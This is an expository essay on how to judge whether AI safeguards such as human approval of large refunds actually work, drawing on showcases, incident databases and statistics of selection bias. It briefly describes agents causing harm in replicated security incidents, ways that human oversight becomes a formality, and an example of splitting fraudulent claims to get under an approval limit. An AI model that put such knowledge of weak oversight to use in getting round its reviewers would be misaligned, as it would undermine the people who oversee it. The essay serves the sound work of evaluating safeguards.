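# Learning which AI safeguards work from success stories and from failure reports

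## What evidence could show that an AI safeguard works?

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system that an organisation uses for real work. Some safeguards require a person to approve certain actions; others monitor the system or restrict what it can reach. Organisations have many safeguards to choose from but know little about which ones reduce harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes technical safeguards as improving but still significantly limited. It also finds, as quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells, that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of most risk management measures "remains limited". Organisations often copy what seems to have gone well elsewhere, and whether that is sensible depends on what would count as evidence that a safeguard works.

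### A refund agent

In an invented example, an online retailer lets an AI agent, a language model connected to its order and payment systems, read customers' complaints and pay refunds. The agent pays refunds of up to $200 on its own. It also prepares larger refunds, but a staff member must approve them before any money is sent.

Real companies face the same choice. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends human oversight of actions such as authorising large refunds until confidence in the agent grows. In *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a post on a Shopify developer forum, someone planning a refund agent asked those who had already shipped one what had "proven mandatory in production".

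The agent's work with real customers' money is a deployment rather than a test. The approval rule is the safeguard. An incident is an event in which the AI system contributed to harm. For example, the agent accepts a forged photograph of a broken television, the approver allows the refund, and the retailer loses $900. If the approver spots the forgery, the attempt is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The agent can also harm the customer, for instance by rejecting an honest claim.

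People who keep records define "incident" differently. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the OECD and the EU's AI Act count harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, also includes near harm. In aviation, as Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* explains, the harmful event is an "accident", and an "incident" is an event that substantially raised the risk of one. The spotted forgery would therefore count as an incident under only some of these definitions.

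A count of incidents means little without the exposure, which Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) define in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Ten wrong refunds are a rate of 1% if there were 1,000 requests, but 0.01% if there were 100,000. They point out that raw counts combine how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use does harm. They propose stating in advance who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period. The retailer might ask how many of the refunds above $200 that the agent recommends lead to a wrong payment each year.

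When the retailer looks at other companies, it also needs to consider the adoption rate, which is the share of all deployments, successful or not, that use a given safeguard. If nine in ten refund agents have an approval limit, thriving and failing competitors alike probably have one. Real adoption rates are hard to find. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides a rough substitute. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running code or sending a message), 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. But these are shares of actions, not deployments, so a coding agent that makes thousands of small edits counts far more than an agent that pays a few refunds a day. The figures also cover only one provider's customers, and the company's own model classified the tool calls.

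### What "works" means

The approval rule works if the retailer and its customers suffer less harm from the deployment with the rule than they would have without it. If H₁ is the harm in a year with the rule and H₀ is the harm there would have been in that same year without it, the rule's effect is H₀ − H₁. The retailer can at best observe H₁, and nobody can observe H₀ because the year happened only once, with the rule in force.

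Suppose the agent sends 400 refunds above $200 to the approvers in a year, and eight of them are wrong. The approvers stop six, but the payment company's own fraud check would have blocked two of those six anyway. Six wrong refunds would therefore have gone out without the rule, and two went out with it, so the rule prevented four, although the approvers' log records six catches. This count assumes that the rule changes nothing else, which is doubtful. A fraudster who learns of the limit can make five claims of $190, which shifts some of the harm to smaller refunds that no approver reviews.

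The retailer can't observe H₀, so it has to estimate it from a comparison group of similar deployments that lacked the safeguard or had a different outcome. Much of the difficulty is in deciding which deployments count as similar.

### One good year

Suppose the retailer ends the year knowing of no wrong payment above $200. That gives management less reason to be pleased with the rule than it thinks.

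The agent may not have met a hard case. If the approvers contribute nothing and one large refund in 200 would go wrong, the chance of a clean year over 400 refunds is still about 13%. If only one in 1,000 would go wrong, the chance is 67%. This arithmetic treats each refund as independent, but fraud tends to come in bursts, when someone finds a trick and repeats it. At the same average rate, bursts make a clean year even more likely.

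A lack of reported harm may also mean that harm occurred and nobody noticed. An honest customer whose claim the agent rejects will complain, but a customer who receives $900 for a television that works will not. Automated monitoring does not catch every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases, and that figure covers only incidents that were detected. Mengesha and colleagues list treating missing data as an absence of harm among the basic faults of incident counting.

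Something other than the approvers may also have prevented problems that year, such as the payment company's check or an update to the model. The approval log will not show whether the approvers made the difference. If staff approved nearly every refund unchanged, *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) suggests this could mean either that the model was good or that the review was a formality. The paper uses the term "fictional human oversight" for review by people who lack the practical capacity to judge independently. Its proposed measures include the time spent on each case, how often reviewers override the system, and how many deliberately planted errors they detect.

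A retailer could easily try the last of these by slipping 20 forged claims into the approvers' queue over a few months. If the approvers catch three, they contributed little to the clean year. If they catch 18, the rule can prevent harm, though how much it did prevent depends on how many real forgeries arrived.

A harm rate that falls over several years is better evidence than one clean year, but neither shows that the approval rule in particular worked, since better models or easier customers would also lower the rate. Mengesha and colleagues classify a trend as "mitigating" when exposure grows but harm per unit of exposure does not, and they take it as a sign that existing safeguards are working. That is a reasonable first guess about safeguards as a whole.

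### Evidence with a comparison in it

The retailer could run a trial. For each refund above $200, a computer would decide at random whether to send it to an approver or straight to payment, and an auditor would later check the refunds in both groups. Because the refunds are assigned at random, a difference in wrong payments larger than chance would produce is due to the rule. But with the numbers above, six wrong payments in 400 without the rule and two with it, the retailer would need about 1,550 refunds in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting that many would take nearly eight years, and the retailer would have replaced the agent several times by then. Few organisations can measure a safeguard against rare harm by themselves, which is a good reason to want other people's records.

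Researchers can make harm common in tests by giving agents tasks chosen to be risky. *AIR* (2026), a paper on incident response for AI agents, describes a system that writes new guardrail rules after each incident. One experiment used 100 sampled tasks for an embodied agent, one that acts through a physical or simulated body, and started without any such rules. Incidents fell from 67 in the first round to 5 in the second and 2 in the third. For an agent that operates a computer, on 50 tasks, they fell from 8 to 1 to 0. Luck does not explain the drop from 67 to 5, but the rules came from incidents of the same type as those in the later rounds, so the result concerns familiar hazards.

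*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) uses a stricter design. It rebuilt incidents, each in its own environment, had AI agents go through them again, and changed one element at a time. In the incident condition, the five models caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. A note that named both the hazard and its consequence lowered harm for all five. To check that this was due to the note's content and not just the extra text, the study also tested a neutral note of equal length, and harm stayed between 83% and 98%. Restating the rule in the user's message left harm at 67% to 80%, which suggests that a firmly worded instruction is not enough as a main safeguard.

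In the same experiments, differences between individual replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, differences between root causes 18%, and differences between models 2%. Comparison groups therefore need to be chosen with caution, because two retailers with the same model and the same kind of fault might have very different harm rates for reasons specific to their own systems. Laboratory results also may not carry over to deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

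When nobody can compare outcomes with and without a safeguard, people sometimes estimate what difference it would have made. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) does this for 52 publicly reported incidents from 2016 to January 2026, judging whether layered safeguards would have prevented each one, made it less severe or made no difference. The paper treats the result as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as causal proof for every incident. That seems right. Such judgements are useful for finding candidate safeguards, but the people making them already know how each incident ended and cannot observe what would have happened with the safeguards in place.

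### Three meanings of success

If the retailer publishes an article calling its refund agent a success, it could mean that the project made money, that nobody observed any harm, or that the approval rule prevented harm. Financial accounts are enough to support a claim that the project made money. A claim that there was no harm is only as reliable as the search for it, and showing that the rule prevented harm requires some comparison with what happens without it.

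A project's success or failure doesn't show whether its safeguard works. The retailer might save $300,000 in staff time, lose $50,000 to wrong refunds it never finds, and rightly call the project a success. Or the rule might stop a lot of fraud while the project loses money because customers won't wait two days for approval.

Published success stories usually report financial gains, or the savings in time and increases in output that lead to them. *AI moves from pilot to production* (Li and Basso, 2026) presents 16 deployments that the World Economic Forum selected for their results. One of the organisations, SBP Group, requires human approval for high-risk medical, financial and compliance decisions, much as the retailer does for large refunds. Its listed results are an 83% cut in patient screening time, shorter clinical site investigations, a 30% efficiency gain in some medical work, and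 market analysis in a day instead of a month. These results may be accurate, and the approval rule may be excellent, but none of the figures measures whether the rule prevented harm.

### Where an organisation can look

A showcase is a published collection of deployments that someone chose because they judged them successful. The World Economic Forum runs a prominent one, and promises on its *MINDS* page to show "what actually works". Organisations apply, and the Forum picks among them for impact, novelty and responsibility. *Proof over Promise* (2026), the Forum's white paper on the first cases, describes the applicants as self-selected and says it does not attempt a representative survey.

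Positive deviance is also a way to study success, but investigators start by finding out how everyone is doing in a group that faces the same constraints. They then look for the few who do much better and for what those few do differently. In the 1990s, aid workers used the method in poor Vietnamese villages to learn how some families kept their children well nourished. For refunds, an investigator would take all the shops on one platform that use the same agent, measure wrong payments per refund in each, and visit the shops with the lowest rates.

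Failure reports start from harm or a close call. When Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, introduced the AI Incident Database, it argued that avoiding repeated failures requires making past ones known. In one of its examples, a social network about to launch automatic translation could find the case of a man who was arrested because his "good morning" was translated as "attack them", and decide to label its translations clearly as machine-generated. Such a report shows that a hazard is real and often how the harm came about, but it seldom includes how many similar deployments had no incident.

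Success stories are still worth reading because an organisation needs to know about a safeguard's feasibility (whether anyone can run it in a working business, and how) as well as its effectiveness (whether it reduces harm). One honest case is enough to show that a safeguard is feasible. Someone who has run one can tell the retailer's managers how many approvers they need in December, what an approver should see on the screen, and how other shops decided where to set the limit. The forum developer asked for this kind of detail, "real examples, war stories". OpenAI's guide, which draws on numerous customer deployments, offers some, such as rating each of an agent's tools by whether its actions are reversible, what permissions it requires and how much money is at stake, and using the rating to decide when to pause for a check or call in a person.

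Failure reports often cannot show which safeguards work. They describe arrangements that broke, so even many accounts of stolen refunds would not describe an approval queue that kept up with demand. Someone who read only these reports might conclude that no retailer should let an AI agent pay refunds, when several may be doing so without much trouble.

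## What do published collections of AI successes record?

The World Economic Forum, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency) and several governments publish collections of dozens or hundreds of AI successes. What readers can learn about safeguards from these collections depends on how the publishers choose cases and what they require each entry to contain.

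### Getting into MINDS

The World Economic Forum's MINDS (Meaningful, Intelligent, Novel, Deployable Solutions) programme accepts applications from organisations of any size, sector or country, and hundreds have applied. *Proof over Promise*, which covers the first two rounds, reports that 38% of applicants came from information technology. About 30% of applications came from partnerships, often between a technology provider and one customer.

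The World Economic Forum's programme selects cases on three criteria. Impact means measurable economic, environmental or social results, with some credit for the potential to scale. Novelty means a new AI-driven solution to a persistent problem. Responsibility means that the applicant complies with local regulations and builds responsible practices into the design and running of its system. The Forum draws up a shortlist and an independent council chooses the winners, according to *From Potential to Performance* (2026), the Forum's press release for the white paper. Programme staff and council members hold interviews before the final choice, and the Forum then publishes each selected case with a few headline results. The Forum counts 49 selected cases so far, involving 78 organisations.

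A failed deployment can drop out at any of these steps. If the retailer had switched off its refund agent after a month of forged claims, it would have had little reason to apply, and any application would have scored badly on impact. The Forum acknowledges this self-selection and describes the applicants as enthusiastic about sharing how they use AI.

The World Economic Forum offers selected organisations "global exposure" through its media channels and publications, recognition at major events, and an audience of AI executives. This is excellent advertising for a technology provider that applies with a customer, so applicants have good reason to be enthusiastic. That incentive affects which projects a company puts forward and which figures it reports, though it doesn't make the published results false.

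### What the entries measure

*Proof over Promise* lists "measurable impacts" for 33 cases. Most are savings of time or money, gains in output or accuracy, or cuts in energy use. For example, PepsiCo saves over $100,000 a year per production line, and Lenovo spots supply disruptions up to two weeks earlier. No entry mentions an incident that the AI system contributed to, and none compares results with and without a safeguard.

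The entry that comes closest to measuring harm is about Cambridge Industries, whose drones watch construction sites in African cities and flag dangers. The World Economic Forum credits the system with 3,000 safety alerts and a 50% fall in safety incidents on site. These incidents are construction accidents that the AI was meant to prevent, so the figure doesn't measure harm the AI caused. The entry also omits the number of incidents and the amount of construction work done. The fall could therefore be from 400 incidents to 200 or from four to two, and a slowdown in construction could explain part of it.

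Accuracy figures can also leave unclear how much a safeguard helps. Landing Med's system in China screens samples for cervical cancer and passes difficult ones to human experts. It correctly identifies 90% of positive cases, which the entry presents as an improvement on manual checks. That comparison is useful for deciding whether to adopt the system, but judging the safeguard requires knowing how many of the AI's mistakes the experts catch. The entry doesn't make clear whether the 90% already includes their corrections.

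Some of the results in the white paper are targets or projections. The table of impacts lists "Projects delivered 18% faster" for KPMG and SAP's software migration assistant, but in a box later in the paper the project is only "aiming for" that figure. Siemens and EthonAI's entry includes projected savings and a target of zero customer complaints. Phagos, which designs treatments for bacterial infections in animals, has a 100% success rate in live chickens against salmonella in the table, but against *E. coli* in the longer description. These discrepancies may be editing slips, and both Phagos figures could be true. But the white paper does not explain how anyone checked the numbers, so they are best treated as the applicants' own.

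### The evidence on safeguards

In its chapter on responsible AI, the World Economic Forum describes organisations that build controls such as model monitoring, bias detection and secure data pipelines into their systems. It concludes, "These safeguards cut risk and speed deployment", but offers little evidence for this. Just before that sentence, it gives the examples of the battery maker CATL and the materials company Deep Principle, which have several layers of security and automated compliance checks. The Forum does not report how many security breaches or compliance failures either company had before or after adding the controls, or compare how long a launch took with and without them.

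Elsewhere, the white paper reports that CATL cut prototype development time by 46% and that Deep Principle cut the cost of some experiments by 30–50%. Those figures describe what the AI does for battery design and chemistry, not the effects of the controls. The controls may well have reduced risk too, and automatic compliance checks plausibly help a company launch faster, but the white paper asserts this without showing it.

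The chapter is more useful on human oversight, where it sorts the selected organisations into three models:

- Under **full autonomy with human override**, the AI acts alone and a person can step in. Siemens and Schneider Electric let AI control building temperatures this way, because mistakes are small and reversible.
- Under **bounded autonomy**, the AI decides for itself within a fixed set of permitted actions. The examples are Lenovo's and Fujitsu's supply-chain systems and EXL's coding assistants.
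- Under **human-governed autonomy**, a person must validate the AI's output before anyone acts on it. Ant Group's diagnostic AI and the grid management of the State Grid Corporation of China work like this.

The retailer's refund agent combines two of these, with bounded autonomy up to $200 and human approval above it. The scheme is a sensible way to think about where to put people. The Forum goes further and writes that the approach "shows" that human involvement should be proportional to the potential impact of a decision, but it shows only that some selected organisations arrange things that way. Nobody reports how often Ant Group's doctors overrule the AI, or whether Schneider Electric's customers would be better off with more supervision.

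Li and Basso make a stronger claim about the third round. They write that human oversight, safeguards and ways to roll back changes "are now standard from day one" for agent-based systems. Of the 16 case descriptions that follow, four mention people reviewing the AI's output or staying involved in its work, and none mentions a way to roll back changes. The descriptions are only a few sentences long, so the organisations may have safeguards that aren't mentioned. Responsible practice was also an entry criterion, so finding safeguards in many of the selected cases would mostly reflect the entry rules.

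### What happens to the others

The Forum's publications include rejected applicants only in percentages. For example, about 75% of applicants reinvest the returns from their AI projects, and applicants rank limited technical infrastructure among their top three obstacles. Li and Basso add that half of the "verified applicants" to the third round increased output per person or unit. The Forum evidently has information on many more deployments than it describes, but all of them belong to organisations that thought they had a success worth entering.

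The World Economic Forum's *Proof over Promise* also claims that organisations that focus narrowly on technology or short-term returns "consistently struggle to scale AI". The white paper describes no such organisation, so readers can't check whether those that struggled worked differently from the 33 winners, or whether some of them had the same safeguards.

Follow-up is also rare. Li and Basso revisit one first-round case, the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, a year after its selection. Foxconn has extended its system to more than 300 production lines, cut the time it takes to respond to anomalies by 47% and improved energy efficiency by 30%. The original entry reported less work when a line changes products, faster problem resolution and shorter production cycles. The update uses different measures, so it doesn't show whether the original gains lasted, though the wider rollout suggests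 that Foxconn is satisfied. The article has no updates on the other 17 cases from that round.

### The ITU's and India's collections

The ITU received 234 submissions from 32 countries for *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* (2025) and accepted 160 of them (68%) for an interim report. It called these an initial selection made under time pressure, so the other 74 did not necessarily fail its criteria, which included clarity and completeness, a justification for the project, and alignment with the programme's aims. A committee of 32 experts helped review the submissions, and 16 scholars then worked with the submitters to refine and document them.

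Many entries do not describe deployed systems. A tomato disease detector from Tanzania, with 98.6% accuracy, was piloted on a university's demonstration farm. The stated aim of a virtual yoga instructor project from India is to "develop an AI algorithm" for correcting poses. The standard format has headings for a summary, a description, requirements, a diagram of how the system works and references, but none for incidents or limitations, so a submitter has to volunteer them.

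The ITU discusses difficulties more openly than the Forum does, in a chapter of lessons. It notes that many users of smart-home and smart-city systems struggle to operate them, that accessibility tools have problems with hardware and trust, and that intelligent transport has gaps in large-scale deployment. But it reports these difficulties by sector, so a reader can't find out which project ran into trouble, what safeguards it had or whether it recovered.

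ITU's 2024 call for submissions, *Innovate for impact*, also offered submitters a chance at mentoring, prizes and resources, as well as a place at the AI for Good summit in Geneva. By July 2026 the programme's workshop was titled "The Winning AI Use Cases" and included an awards ceremony. The collection has kept growing, and ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact Interim Report 2026* (2026) lists roughly 250 cases. At least one service, the driverless taxi service Apollo Go, has an entry in both years, under different titles.

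For its AI Impact Summit in February 2026, India planned a casebook on AI in agriculture. IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, invited people with "successful, scalable, inclusive, ethical and impactful" uses of AI to write chapters and appear before policymakers and development partners at the summit. The makers of an app that gave wrong pest warnings, leading farmers to spray healthy crops, would not have qualified, however much other developers could have learned from them. Reviewers also had little time to visit farms and check claims, because submissions closed on 11 January, evaluation was due to end that month, and the launch followed in mid-February.

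### A collection about safeguards

The UK government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques comes closer to what the retailer needs. Assurance techniques are ways of checking whether an AI system is trustworthy, such as audits, impact assessments and bias tests. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit, launched the portfolio with the trade association techUK in June 2023. GOV.UK's index page *Document type* lists 75 entries.

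Each entry here is about the safeguard itself. But the people describing a technique often sell it, which gives them a strong reason to choose cases that went smoothly. Computer Weekly lists Babl AI, which audits automated hiring tools, and the chip maker Nvidia among the first contributors, alongside public bodies such as the Alan Turing Institute.

DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* states that including a case study does not mean endorsing the technique, and that the aim is to show "the range of possible options". CDEI's *From principles to practice* (2023) relates each technique to the principles in the government's white paper on AI regulation, which helps a company find a technique for, say, fairness. Finding out whether the technique reduces unfair decisions, and by how much, would require outcome data from the companies that use it.

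The table compares the four collections by their published rules and formats. For India it describes the call for submissions.

| Collection | Who submits | Who selects | Outcome sought or reported | Safeguards described? | Rejected, abandoned or harmful deployments? | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum: MINDS | Organisations, alone or with a partner | Forum shortlists; independent council chooses | Savings, speed, output, accuracy, energy use | In some entries, usually briefly | Rejected applicants only in overall statistics | One case, Foxconn, with the third round |
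| ITU: Innovate for Impact | Companies, universities, public bodies | ITU, with an expert committee | Varies; some entries are pilots or plans | No standard heading | Difficulties summarised by sector, without failed cases | Authors and scholars refine entries; no later outcome check announced |
| IndiaAI: agriculture casebook | Researchers, innovators, practitioners | IndiaAI and partners | Measurable value to farmers | "Ethical" use is a condition | Call invites only successes | None announced in the call |
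| DSIT: assurance portfolio | Auditors, vendors, companies, institutes | CDEI, at first with techUK | Relevance to UK regulatory principles | Yes, they are the subject | Outside its stated aim | New case studies added over time |

### What the organisers want

It would be unfair to fault these collections for not doing what their organisers never attempted, and starting with examples that work was sensible given their aims. The Forum wants to inspire other organisations and put their leaders in touch. The ITU wants to support developers in places with few resources, and its report stresses local data, training and access to mentors. In the UK, Scott's *Introducing CDEI’s Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques* explains that a lack of knowledge and skills was holding companies back from using assurance, so the original call, techUK and CDEI's *AI Assurance case studies*, aimed to "drive awareness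 and use".

Some entries also contain design details worth trying. In the Chinese region of Guangxi, an AI agent recommends adjustments to the power grid when a transmission route might overload. Li and Basso report that the system checks each recommendation against operating limits and tests it in a simulation, and that operators then review it before it takes effect. Severe overloads fell by about 90%. That figure is for the whole system, so it is unclear whether the drop came from the simulation, the operators or better forecasts. Still, running automated checks before human review is a useful idea. The retailer could have software reject any refund larger than the original payment before a person sees the claim, which would give the approvers more time to examine the photographs.

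The contacts may be even more useful than the entries. The ITU prints names and email addresses with its cases, and MINDS brings its members together to share what they have learned. Someone who would never publish an account of a failed safeguard might describe it over the phone, and might also say how often staff overrule the AI and what they switched off in the first month.

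## Can a set of successes show which safeguards work?

Some safeguards appear in many success stories. Suppose a showcase of refund agents features 22 retailers, and 18 of them have an approval limit like the one described earlier. The limit may have helped them succeed, but the same count could arise because nearly every retailer has a limit, or because the organisers prefer retailers that have one.

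### Why a safeguard turns up in success stories

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 retailers with refund agents, 600 have an approval limit and 400 do not. Of the retailers with a limit, 180 (30%) succeed, compared with 80 (20%) of those without one. The organisers find and publish 10% of the successes with a limit and 5% of those without one, so readers see 18 retailers with a limit and four without.

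The arithmetic is simplest with odds, meaning the number of deployments that use a safeguard divided by the number that don't. The odds are 600/400 = 1.5 among all the retailers and 18/4 = 4.5 among the published successes. To get from 1.5 to 4.5, multiply by 1.5, because the retailers with a limit succeed one and a half times as often, and then by 2, because the organisers publish their successes twice as often. With S for the safeguard and P for probability, the general rule is:

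odds of S among published successes = odds of S among all deployments × P(success with S) / P(success without S) × P(publication of a success with S) / P(publication of a success without S)

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, and it holds for any safeguard and any definition of success. The *adoption odds* are the odds of S among all deployments, which follow from the adoption rate. The *success ratio* compares how often deployments succeed with and without S. The *publication ratio* compares the publication probabilities of successes with and without S, which are their chances of entering the published record.

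Readers of a showcase can count how many entries use S, but that gives them only one of the three numbers they need. Each row of this table describes a hypothetical case in which nine in ten published successes use an approval limit.

| Adoption rate | Adoption odds | Success ratio | Publication ratio | Odds among published successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
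| 60% | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 75% | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.5 | 2 | 9 |

The showcase looks the same in two of these worlds, even though in one of them retailers with a limit succeed three times as often as those without, and in the other they succeed half as often.

A useless practice can appear in every success simply because almost everyone adopts it. Jerker Denrell, a researcher on organisational behaviour, gives his students an absurd example, which Krakovsky (2004) relates in an article for Stanford's business school: all successful executives brush their teeth. Failed executives do too. Monitoring and access controls may be similar, in that most organisations deploying AI have some version of them whether or not their projects go well.

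An entry criterion can have the same effect without high adoption. If the organisers accept only deployments that use S, every published success will use S, even if only one deployment in 50 used it and it made outcomes worse. A milder preference, such as the World Economic Forum's responsibility criterion, has a smaller effect.

If a reader could learn the adoption rate and the publication ratio, they could work out the success ratio, but that still wouldn't measure the safeguard's effect. Retailers that pay for approvers may also have better fraud checks and more patient managers, and might have done just as well without the approvers. Retailers may also introduce a limit because they sell expensive televisions and attract more fraud, which would make the limit look worse than it is.

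The definition of success also matters. If a showcase includes only profitable retailers, and the wait for approval drives some customers away, then perhaps 32% of retailers with an approval limit would qualify, compared with 40% of those without one. If half of all retailers use the limit and there is no publication bias, only 44% of the published successes would have it. A reader might conclude that better retailers avoid approval limits, even if the limits prevent most wrong refunds.

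### When harm is rare

Defining success as the absence of harm would make nearly all deployments count as successes, because most do no serious harm in a given year, with or without a particular safeguard. In the following invented example, half of 10,000 deployments use a safeguard, S, and harm occurs in 0.1% of those with it and 1% of those without.

| | With S | Without S | Share that use S |
|---|---|---|---|
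| All deployments | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Deployments with harm | 5 | 50 | 9.1% |
| Deployments without harm | 4,995 | 4,950 | 50.2% |

If the two groups are otherwise alike, S prevents 90% of the harm, and few real safeguards are likely to do as well. But someone who studied all 9,945 successes would find S in 50.2% of them, almost exactly its share of all deployments.

A better safeguard would hardly change this. Without S, 99% of deployments already succeed, and no safeguard can raise that above 100%, so the success ratio cannot exceed 1/0.99, or about 1.01. This limit gets closer to 1 as the harm gets rarer, so success stories provide the least evidence about safeguards against rare disasters.

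A researcher would need a random sample of roughly 380,000 successes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 50.2% from a known adoption rate of 50% at the usual 5% significance level. That is 38 times the number of deployments in the example. About ten failures would be enough for the same test. If S made no difference, about five of the ten would use it, and the chance that one or none did would be about 1%. With S as effective as it is here, usually one or none of the ten would use it.

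Fail	data are also less sensitive to errors. Suppose the researcher believes that the adoption rate is 50% when it is really 51%. S would then appear in 51.2% of successes, and the researcher would credit S with a gap about five times larger than the one it causes. Among failures, the share would rise only from 9.1% to 9.4%. Publication bias also distorts successes more. If the organisers publish successes with S just 5% more often than other successes, the share rises to 51.4%, and the bias is much larger than the effect of S. If people report failures with S twice as often as other failures, S still appears in only 17% of the reports, far below its adoption rate.

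In the example, however, someone would have to monitor about 1,800 deployments to find ten failures, because only 55 in 10,000 go wrong.

Failures alone can't show which safeguards work either. The 9.1% is evidence for S only because half of all deployments use it. If just 9.1% of all deployments used S, the same figure would mean that S had no effect, whether it came from ten failures or 1,000. If 2% used it, deployments with S would be failing about five times as often as the others. This could happen if S does harm, or if organisations mostly adopt it where the danger is greatest. If a journalist reads 55 accounts of AI failures and notices that 50 of the organisations had no approval rule, the pattern is worth investigating, but it isn't yet enough to justify recommending approval rules.

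Failure reports have a publication ratio too, and for some safeguards it could be large. An approver who looks at refunds all day is more likely to notice that a claim for a broken television was forged, while a retailer without approvers may never find out. Suppose S prevents nine-tenths of harm. If retailers with approvers discovered and reported ten times as large a share of their failures, S would appear in half of the reports and would seem to have no effect.

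### Bold practices among the survivors

The examples so far concern how often deployments succeed, but showcases also favour large successes, which creates a separate bias. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argues that organisations learn from a skewed sample of other organisations, because most failures have disappeared and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful survivors. Risky practices can therefore look beneficial among the survivors even when they are unrelated to performance in the full population.

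In a simple hypothetical case, a thousand companies adopt a bold practice that yields +10 or −10 with equal chance, and another thousand adopt a cautious one that always yields 0. Both practices yield 0 on average. But the 500 companies that lost 10 go bankrupt or abandon the practice, and nobody writes about them. An observer sees 500 bold companies at +10 and 1,000 cautious ones at 0, so a showcase of the best results would include only bold companies.

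The bold practice can look successful even if it loses on average. Suppose it yields +10 in 30% of cases and −10 in the rest. Its average result is −4, but its visible users all scored +10, so a company that copies them takes a gamble without having seen the users who lost.

Popular business books advise companies to focus on a single core business, and cite successful companies that did. Krakovsky reports that Denrell points to Kodak and Xerox as focused companies too, and says that some such companies perform very poorly over time. Denrell had the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker described them as unusually persistent and good at winning over sceptics, and it struck Denrell that these traits "were also necessary in order to fail spectacularly".

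Fast rollout without staged testing is a likely candidate for this bias in AI deployment. One retailer opens its refund agent to every customer on the first day. Another starts with one customer in 20, watches for a month, and then expands in steps. If the agent is sound, the fast retailer saves a year of staff time and can advertise a launch in three weeks, while the slower one saves less. If fraudsters find a flaw in the agent, the fast retailer loses money on every kind of order before anyone notices, and the slower one loses a twentieth as much. A fast retailer applies to a showcase if its agent was sound and switches the agent off if it had a flaw, so readers of the showcase see the largest savings at retailers that skipped staged testing.

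Nobody has measured how often fast rollouts of AI agents end badly, so how much this distorts existing showcases is a matter of judgement. The argument applies to many safeguards, including spending caps, approval rules and restricted permissions, because they give up some gain to limit a loss. Logging an agent's actions costs little and barely limits what the agent can earn, so the bias against it should be smaller. Showcase organisers who reward responsible practice create a bias towards safeguards, and a reader of the finished collection can't tell which bias is stronger.

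*Moonshots, Investment Booms, and Selection Bias*, an economic model of firms that learn from one another, describes Denrell's argument as implying that observers who neglect the selection will copy what they see, spreading risky and unreliable management practices. That is worse than not knowing which safeguards work. If retailers drop staged testing because the most successful ones did without it, there will be more failures, and most will again go unpublished.

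In a simple model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), the average skill of the survivors may rise at first but eventually fall as selection continues, even though skill is unrelated to risk-taking. An award given to one applicant in 50 may therefore be a worse guide to good practice than one given to one in five.

When Denrell asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had looked at failures, they said no, "because we're interested in success!" Denrell thinks missing data is only part of the problem. Krakovsky reports him saying that people call the same behaviour visionary management when it turns out well and reckless when it turns out badly. Anyone who compares successes with failures should therefore record plain facts, such as the share of customers who had access to the agent in its first week, and avoid labels such as "careful launch".

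### No harm in 49 cases

Even an unbiased set of successes would need to be large before an absence of harm showed that harm was unlikely. Surgeons met this problem when keyhole operations became popular and some teams claimed to have had no deaths or complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of the rule of three, a formula they credit to Hanley. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

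If harm occurs in each case independently with probability p, the chance of no harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the rule, p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

If the World Economic Forum's 49 MINDS cases were a random sample of deployments and none had caused harm, the upper bound on the harm rate would be about 6%. So finding no harm in 49 cases could not distinguish between the two groups in the earlier example. A sample of that size would contain no harmful cases 95% of the time if the true harm rate were 0.1%, and still 61% of the time if it were 1%.

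The 49 winners are also not a random sample. They were included because their outcomes were good, which is called selection on success. They would therefore appear harmless at almost any harm rate, so the bound no longer holds. Following up all of the programme's more than 350 applications would be more informative. If none had caused harm after a year, the upper bound on the harm rate would be just under 1%, though only for the kind of organisation that enters such competitions.

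The same arithmetic applies when AI developers test models. In *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, 29 clean trials bound the failure rate below 10%, 299 below 1%, and 2,995 below 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to collections of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. If a model's true rate is one in 1,000, a test with 313 prompts will produce no harmful answers 73% of the time. Seven of the eight collections the paper reviews are large enough to reliably expose a rate of 1%, but none is large enough for 0.1%.

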